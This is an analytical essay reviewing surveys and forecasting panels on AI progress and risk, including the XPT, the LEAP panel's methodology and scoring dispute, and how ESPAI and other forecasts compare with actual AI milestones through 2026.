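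Calling this a difference in priors doesn't explain where the priors came from. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. People may reasonably expect trusted colleagues to notice important evidence. They may also just follow their friends, and the researchers couldn't distinguish these two explanations.

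Weak engagement probably limited the XPT. One superforecaster thought that discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant complained of hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. But weak engagement can't fully explain the lack of convergence, because the most active participants didn't converge either, and the follow-up offered live conversation, moderators and far more time on a single subject.

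Rosenberg and colleagues also asked each side for the best arguments on both sides, and found that people could summarise their opponents' arguments well. But the sceptics' summary of the case for concern includes nothing like one concerned participant's argument that survival needs many things to go right. The concerned group did include the sceptics' matching argument, that extinction needs many things to go wrong. The sceptics' omission could matter, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards extinction gives a low risk, while multiplying those of the steps towards survival gives a high one. Still, the argument came from one person, and hearing it again probably wouldn't have closed a gap of 20 points.

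How participants were chosen explains the size of the gap in the 2023 project better than it explains why the gap lasted. The organisers chose people for their opposing views, so a large initial gap was part of the design. They may also have chosen people who were unlikely to change their minds, since anyone known for a strong position on AI risk has usually heard the main objections. A random sample of AI researchers, most of whom have thought much less about the subject, might change their minds more, but nobody has tested this with months of structured argument.

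Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change participants' beliefs somewhat more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 completed projects. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample excluded scholars whose collaborations collapsed, which probably makes the results look better than they should. Opponents in these projects could also usually design a study together and see its results, an advantage that a debate about 2100 lacks.

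### What the arguments did produce

The 2023 project narrowed down the source of the disagreement, partly by ruling out plausible explanations. Many sceptics had argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because some people live in very remote places. If that were the main issue, the two sides should have come much closer on a disaster that left many survivors. So the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The two sides remained far apart, with a median of 1% among the sceptics and 32% on the other side.

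The sceptical and concerned groups largely agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

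The survey that followed the XPT also suggests that different timelines account for only part of the disagreement. When participants were told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose to 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption. These ratios are rough because only about two dozen experts answered.

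The sceptics in the 2023 project gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. These forecasts look close, and Rosenberg and colleagues treat them as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less when the question covers a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. The comparison doesn't show whether the longer period or the wider set of outcomes mattered more, and few people can have firm intuitions about events that far ahead.

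People can also agree about what to do without agreeing on a probability. When the XPT organisers asked where extra resources for reducing catastrophic risks should go, both groups favoured AI. One sceptic in the later project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A policymaker deciding whether AI risk deserves more attention may learn more from this agreement than from either group's median.

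Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in policy debates rarely state the probabilities they start from, and that the tournament was meant to make those probabilities visible. A reader who disagrees with a forecast can now look up the reasons for it in the written record and say which one is wrong, which isn't possible with ESPAI's 5% because it came without reasons.

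Experts and superforecasters in the XPT also made short-term forecasts on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have resolved so far and finds that the two groups did about equally well.

### Delphi and IDEA on narrower AI questions

More recent exercises apply older protocols to questions experts can say more about. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) follows the IDEA protocol. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve on a hacking benchmark, then estimated how likely an attack would be to succeed if the attackers had that model. They repeated this for harder tasks.

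*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same protocol on a larger scale. Its model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten risk factors, and experts estimate each one for five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore gives 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, both before and after a workshop run by superforecasters. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), directs the discussion towards trends and areas of disagreement.

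This design allows an easy test of how discussion affects estimates. A workshop can't cover 50 estimates in any depth, so the organisers could randomly choose which ones the group discusses. If the experts revised the discussed estimates much more than the others, the likely cause would be the discussion, and not just the chance to answer twice. The XPT and the adversarial collaboration had no such comparison.

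The largest of these exercises, a Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), measures agreement among 272 experts who rated AI risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw histograms of the ratings and the reasons others had given, and could revise their own ratings. For ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, the study defines consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. On a five-point scale with a median of 4, any answer from 3 to 5 satisfies the first condition, so consensus depends mostly on the second. Experts who moved one point to join the majority would help meet the second condition whether a good argument had persuaded them or they had only seen the histogram.

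## Expert panels on AI that answer repeatedly and give reasons

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which combines features of a mass survey and a structured protocol. Its members get a new survey about once a month. They answer alone, as in a one-shot survey, but they also write down their reasons, can win prizes for accuracy, and sometimes get the same question again.

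### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers the first three surveys, or waves. In all, 339 experts completed at least one: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. These times are probably underestimates, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the page, even to look something up. By comparison, the median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI took 16 minutes for the whole questionnaire.

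Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts. It also gives panellists background information, past figures and a written rule for deciding the outcome of each question. Such background can mislead everyone in the same way. For a question about what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, panellists saw a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an academic paper. A later version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. Anyone who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold increase would have answered 37% if they had seen 4.1%. It is unclear how many people reasoned this way.

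LEAP panellists don't see one another's answers before giving their own, and there is no discussion or second round within a survey. Once the institute has published the results of a wave, they can compare their forecasts with other people's, so when a question returns months later, they may already know how others answered it the first time.

Experts wrote 92 words on average to explain each forecast. People and language models together score these rationales, and the best ones win prizes. The institute keeps the scoring criteria secret so that experts can't write to please the judges. Its researchers also read the rationales to find out why forecasts differ. One expert thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought that highly autonomous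 systems could follow. Both had watched the same events, so seeing each other's number would give them no new evidence.

For many questions, panellists give a range as well as a central estimate. This lets the institute split the variation in forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their means.

Suppose one expert expects a figure of 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's variance is 100, and the disagreement between them adds another 100 because each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%. Half of the variation is therefore uncertainty and half is disagreement. Across all the questions that asked for a range, the actual split was 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement. Even if feedback persuaded every expert to adopt the same central estimate, about half of the variation would remain.

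### Why it helps to follow the same people

Dropout can change a group's forecast even when nobody changes their mind, as happened in the XPT. Comparisons between ESPAI rounds have a similar problem because each round draws a new sample.

The number of experts completing LEAP's survey also fell, by 23% between the first and second waves but only 4% between the second and third. The institute reweights the answers to match the people it originally invited on traits such as age, field and ties to the effective altruism movement (28% of respondents had such ties, against 14% of those invited). Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. Comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one prevents dropout from being mistaken for a change of opinion, although people who stay may still update differently from those who leave.

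### The same question nine months later

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP's first such comparison, made in its eighth wave in April and May 2026. The repeated question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch).

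Panellists divide 100% among the levels, and the institute calculates each person's expected level. For example, someone who gives 30% to Level 7, 50% to Level 8 and 20% to Level 9 has an expected level of

0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9.

A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Mean expected level, same people | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
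| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. One level is a large change, and about a quarter of participants moved further. A person who was certain of Level 7 in 2025 and of Level 8 in 2026 would count as staying within one level, despite going from comparing AI to credit cards to comparing it to electricity.

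Most of this movement cancels out in the averages because people moved in both directions. If the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, the 15% and 11% figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, more than four times the experts' average shift. Some people presumably interpreted the year's news differently, and some probably just gave a different answer the second time. Asking part of the panel again after two weeks, when little had happened, would show how much of the movement is noise.

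The experts' average shift is probably not noise. At least 200 of the 264 were probably experts, since the panel began with only 60 superforecasters. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.9 would typically move the average of 200 people by about 0.06, less than a third of the actual shift. Answering a second time also does not seem to raise answers by itself, since the public's average barely changed.

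It is harder to judge whether a shift of 0.20 was too small. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. This is a reason to expect bigger updates, but the LEAP question is about society in 2040, which also depends on how quickly people adopt the technology and how governments respond. In addition, an expert who already expected fast progress in 2025 had no reason to raise their answer when it happened.

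I think the evidence fits a stable group view with some slow learning, but it can't show how much of the stability is justified. The institute could find out by collecting conditional forecasts in advance and checking whether people later change their views as much as they said they would.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 levels to 0.17. They may have been catching up with the evidence or moving towards the experts' published answers. The institute could separate these explanations by reminding a random half of the panel of the earlier results before repeating a question.

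### When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists?

In the eighth wave, panellists also gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it does.

AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. In a footnote, the institute describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's description sets a higher bar for performance but doesn't require success in every occupation.

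The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts, who gave it a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, rather than 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is around 2057.

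This is ten years later than the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 ESPAI, even though HLMI also includes physical work. The panels differ, and LEAP's question requires a majority to recognise AGI as well as someone to build it. LEAP's definition also refers to every occupation, and ESPAI respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

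### Is a predicted vote a probability?

LEAP plans to settle several questions, including the AGI question, by asking the panel later. An earlier question of this kind, asked in the first wave, caused a dispute. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match at that time. On average, experts predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

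The LEAP paper originally presented these figures as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* did the same. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated the 23% figure as the odds experts gave to AI company leaders' timeline.

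Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) mainly objects that a prediction that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" doesn't reveal how likely the forecaster thinks rapid progress is. Similarly, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the arithmetic. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panellist also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

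0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

This is well above 23%, and LEAP asked for something different again, the share of panellists who would choose "rapid". Suppose the panellist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. No single number describes this belief, so the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, as titotal reports, the best answer is the weighted average, 36%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is 20%, because it has a 77% chance of being exactly right.

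The calculation can also run backwards. Let r be the predicted share, a the share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share expected to choose it otherwise. Under squared-error scoring, the probability of rapid progress is

p = (r − b) / (a − b).

If r = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, p is about 4%. If the panellist trusts the panel completely (a = 100% and b = 0), p is 23%. The published average could therefore reflect very different beliefs about AI.

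Another of Bouchard's analogies is less convincing. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Bouchard argues that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, because the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%. But under squared-error scoring the best answer is 51%, the same as the respondent's probability of an eruption. The two match because volcanologists would agree on whether the volcano had erupted. AI experts probably won't agree as closely on whether progress was rapid.

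Few panellists are likely to have done any of this arithmetic. The scenario descriptions took up more than three pages, and by the end many people may have forgotten the exact question and given the probability of each scenario instead. According to titotal, one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted making this mistake. Nobody knows how many others did, so it is unclear what the average of 23% measures.

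### The institute's defence and correction

The institute's researchers asked about the panel's later opinion because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A poll of the panel will have a definite result, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The poll is also more closely tied to events than the reciprocal scoring in the XPT, where participants predicted forecasts that other people made before anything had happened. By 2030 the panel will at least have seen the previous five years of AI progress.

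Ezra Karger also argued that the question separates a person's stubbornness from their view of the experts as a group. Someone who will always call progress rapid can still predict that most colleagues won't. In reply, titotal argued that one number can't separate opinions about AI from opinions about the panel, and suggested asking three questions instead. Forecasters would give the probability of each scenario, the probability that each would be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with them if a given scenario came true. The institute could score the second and third answers, and the first would show what people believed.

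By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the paper and its announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the paper's five main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair for the paper as a whole, but the mistake concerned one of its few questions about the overall pace of AI progress.

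### How slow is slow progress?

Bouchard's first objection was to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do about half of all day-long freelance software jobs, write a short song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a week's family holiday. Household robots in some homes can make coffee and unload a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. Bouchard thought this was already close to AGI, and wanted the lowest scenario to describe a world in which progress had nearly stopped.

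One LEAP co-author pointed out that a panellist who expected such a world could still choose "slow" as the best match. But the options may have influenced what people considered normal. Partition dependence would also pull answers towards an even split of 33% each, and a fourth option for very little progress would have changed that split.

The same author replied that more scenarios would make the survey longer and that no single question can cover everything. Some respondents had even complained that the slow scenario had already happened. Since then, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so the software part of the scenario looks much less ambitious than it did to Bouchard in 2025. This doesn't settle the objection that the available options may have distorted what panellists reported at the time. To test that, the institute would have to show different sets of scenarios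 to random halves of the panel. The author said LEAP was including framing tests and would publish more about them.

### Using the scenarios again

The panel assessed the three scenarios again in February 2026, in a shortened version of the economics survey by Karger and colleagues. The median LEAP expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and the middle half of answers ranged from 10% to 30%. All three figures are the same as in the first wave.

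The question may not have been a true repeat, so the answers may not be as stable as they look. The institute describes the later question about AI's impact as its first update of a first-wave question, and the economics survey reported its scenario results as probabilities. If LEAP's February question also asked for a probability, the matching answers would suggest that many panellists had been giving probabilities all along. Panellists may also have remembered their earlier numbers.

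Economists in the main economics survey gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 10%, while economists on the LEAP panel gave it 20%. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in sample or timing could explain the gap. The main survey also took participants about eight hours, and the extra thought may have lowered their estimates, but the comparison can't separate this effect from the other differences.

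Later waves asked for forecasts conditional on the scenarios. In the ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert forecasts a US life expectancy of 85 years in 2100 after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

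These questions avoid the confusion between votes and probabilities because panellists assume that a scenario is true. But their answers still depend on how the scenario is described. The 2% estimate for slow progress applies to a world with capable software agents and household robots, so it is weak evidence about the risk if AI had stopped improving in 2025. The published highlights of the ninth and tenth waves include no further repeated questions, so the question about AI's impact by 2040 remains LEAP's clearest repeat measurement.

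LEAP's structure did not protect it from a badly worded question. Panellists had plenty of time, wrote down their reasons and could win money for accuracy, yet many may have answered a different question from the one asked. The institute asked about a future vote because it wanted to be able to score the answers, and this contributed to the problem. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people talk aloud as they answer, and a dozen such interviews would probably have revealed the confusion.

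Researchers may still be able to partly correct for this by sorting the written reasons into those that discuss how the panel will vote and those that discuss only how fast AI will advance, then comparing the two groups' forecasts. LEAP dropped another question, about the use of AI in schools, because too many people had misunderstood it.

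## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but several surveys and panels also asked about events that were months or a few years away. Enough of those deadlines have passed to show how close each group came and in which direction it missed. These results are weaker evidence about the methods used to collect answers, because the exercises also differed in their questions, dates and participants.

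### The tournament's short-range questions

By mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had known outcomes. Four were about the abilities of AI systems. Three of these were about performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

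| Probability given in 2022 to what happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives a product about 65 times higher for the experts, so the results would favour them by that factor if the four tests were independent. But anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed on all four, so the results amount to little more than one or two independent tests.

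*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar result from an experiment by Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and on benchmarks such as MATH the actual score was far into the upper tail of their predictions. Todd's October 2026 review ranked the two groups in the same order as the XPT did.

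Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

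Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either one, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median still didn't beat the trend formula, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula.

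Pooling the answers therefore mattered much more than whom the organisers asked. One-shot surveys also pool answers, but the XPT's median combines forecasts from people who had spent months reading each other's arguments. The size of the gain therefore doesn't show what pooling would have achieved without discussion.

The most direct way to test whether discussion improved accuracy would be to compare the scores of each participant's first private forecast and last forecast on these 38 questions, and do the same for the group medians. The institute's summary doesn't include this comparison. Even if the final forecasts were better, some of the improvement could have come from news between June and October 2022, because the study had no comparison group whose members forecast alone during those months.

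Accuracy on the short-range questions was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, with all correlations close to zero. This weakens the inference from the tournament's reciprocal scores that better forecasters see less risk. The people who best predicted other forecasters' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but those who best predicted actual events did not. The result isn't conclusive, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

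### What AI researchers predicted in 2016

The one-shot surveys have a longer record. In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers estimated when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, such as folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) checked the median answers, but only those given in the fixed-probabilities format.

In the survey, a milestone was "feasible" if a leading laboratory "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Levermore looked for public demonstrations, so he allowed a year for implementation and scored the forecasts for the first 5.5 of the 6.5 years since the survey. By his reading, the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be feasible by then, and ten had happened.

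His table also shows the direction of the misses:

| Status in February 2023 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Happened, and the median date had arrived | 4 |
| Happened before the median date | 6 |
| Had not happened, although the median date had arrived | 4 |
| Had not happened, and the median date was still ahead | 18 |

In general, AI had moved faster than expected on text and code, and more slowly on games and robotics. For example, it transcribed speech and wrote simple Python code earlier than forecast, but beat the best StarCraft players and folded laundry later than forecast.

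The median forecasts had a one-outcome Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. When Levermore recalculated the score with every forecast date 1.5 times later, it rose to 0.27, and with every date 1.5 times sooner, it rose to 0.29. Both scores are worse, so the researchers had judged the overall pace about right.

The researchers were less good at judging which milestones would come first. A forecast that gives every milestone the same 28% chance, based only on their expectation of nine successes, scores 0.22, almost as good as theirs. Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31, which he takes as some evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the evidence is weaker than his single shuffle suggests.

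With only 32 milestones, individual rulings also affect the average score. Reversing Levermore's ruling on one milestone with a 10% forecast would have moved the average by 0.025, nearly as much as making every forecast 1.2 times sooner. Some rulings could easily have gone the other way. For example, Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* treats the same forecast as a success.

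Asterisk counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. Only one milestone, superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which they gave it a 90% chance of being reached. On both readings, the 2016 forecasts had no strong bias either way as of early 2023.

The later ESPAI rounds may have done worse. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 repeated milestones had later dates in the newer surveys than in 2016. If the 2016 dates were about right overall, the later dates would tend to be too late. The organisers also kept every 2016 task in the questionnaire whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it, so a respondent could give a future date for something existing systems could do. No one seems to have scored the 2022 and 2023 milestones in a way comparable to Levermore's.

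His own scoring also needs updating, because the median forecast date had passed for only eight of the 32 milestones in February 2023 but has passed for 28 by the end of 2026. For mathematics, at least, the comparison has changed completely. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of routinely devising and proving theorems fit for top journals within 50 years.

An update could also help settle which question format gives better forecasts. The 2016 survey assigned people to formats at random, and the "next 10 years" it asked about ended in 2026. Researchers who gave dates expected an even chance of an AI-composed top-forty song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. If AI can now do it, the squared errors are 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.53 for the second, where lower is better. If not, they are 0.25 and 0.08. One milestone is weak evidence,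 but scoring all 32 in both formats would compare the formats on real AI outcomes, using similar groups of people who answered in the same month with the same evidence available.

### An open survey for 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how AI would progress during 2025. The format was close to a one-shot survey, but the respondents were very different from the ESPAI sample. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of turning out extremely badly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

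| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
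| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for one on hacking contests that was far off. Forecasters predicted large changes, so a formula that assumed no change would have done very badly.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the organisers, whose starting figure included OpenAI revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct figure, so the outdated number accounts for roughly 40% of the miss.

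Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks its models pose: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average one-outcome Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy.

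These results show that people can forecast benchmarks well a year ahead without months of structured discussion. But XPT participants were looking two or three years ahead and answered before ChatGPT existed, so the comparison doesn't show that structure is useless. The AI Digest respondents were also enthusiasts who expected fast progress, which is what happened in 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the accurate benchmark forecasts would naively put the world on track for HLMI in 2030, as the median respondent expected. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. In the XPT, too, neither side of the long-range disagreement made more accurate short-range forecasts. One reason, Epoch AI points out, is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those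 scores matter.

The survey also shows how much the available evidence can change in a few weeks. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the highest known score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. About a third of the respondents answered before the announcement and two thirds after it. Anyone comparing two groups of forecasters would have to make sure that a difference between them wasn't due to one group answering later.

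### Panel forecasts that events overtook

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has produced a few early results. In its fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

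Because the test set had only 15 problems, a few more correct answers could look like five years of progress in a few weeks. A score of 14% is about two correct answers, and 33% is five. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that when the question was asked, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that at least one model could solve. The forecast was still too low, but ability rose less than the percentages suggest.

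Something similar happened in the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Panellists forecast the longest tasks that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a starting value of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than seven months of the year remained, and much stronger models have come out since, so all three medians are very probably too low.

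Early results like these make forecasters look as if they underestimated AI progress more than they may have. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Suppose a panel makes 20 forecasts for December, ten too low and ten too high. By June, models might have beaten four of the low forecasts, while none of the high ones could have been proved wrong, so a reader might conclude that the panel always underestimates AI. The XPT and AI Digest results are less affected because their organisers scored questions at set deadlines, and those results still show that forecasters underestimated most AI abilities.

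LEAP's median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while its median expert expected this in 2030. The XPT's finding that experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters may therefore not hold for forecasts made in 2026. Perhaps the superforecasters had learned from their earlier errors.

### One question in two surveys

ESPAI and LEAP both asked about AI solving a famous problem in mathematics, and AI has now solved one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026.

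ESPAI respondents in 2023 considered a milestone in which an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, would "solve one without more input from humans". LEAP's panel forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, and *Wave 2* (2025) gives their answers.

| | ESPAI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the survey | October 2023 | August–September 2025 |
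| Respondents | About 250 AI researchers | 277 experts |
| Problems that count | Any on a list of long-standing unsolved problems | Millennium Prize Problems only |
| Role of AI | Solves it alone | Solves it or substantially assists |
| Required event | A leading laboratory could do it within a year | AI does it by the given date |
| Forecast | 50% by about 2050 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

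On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an internal AI system about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the proof shows smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. This proof had already answered both surveys' questions when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in November.

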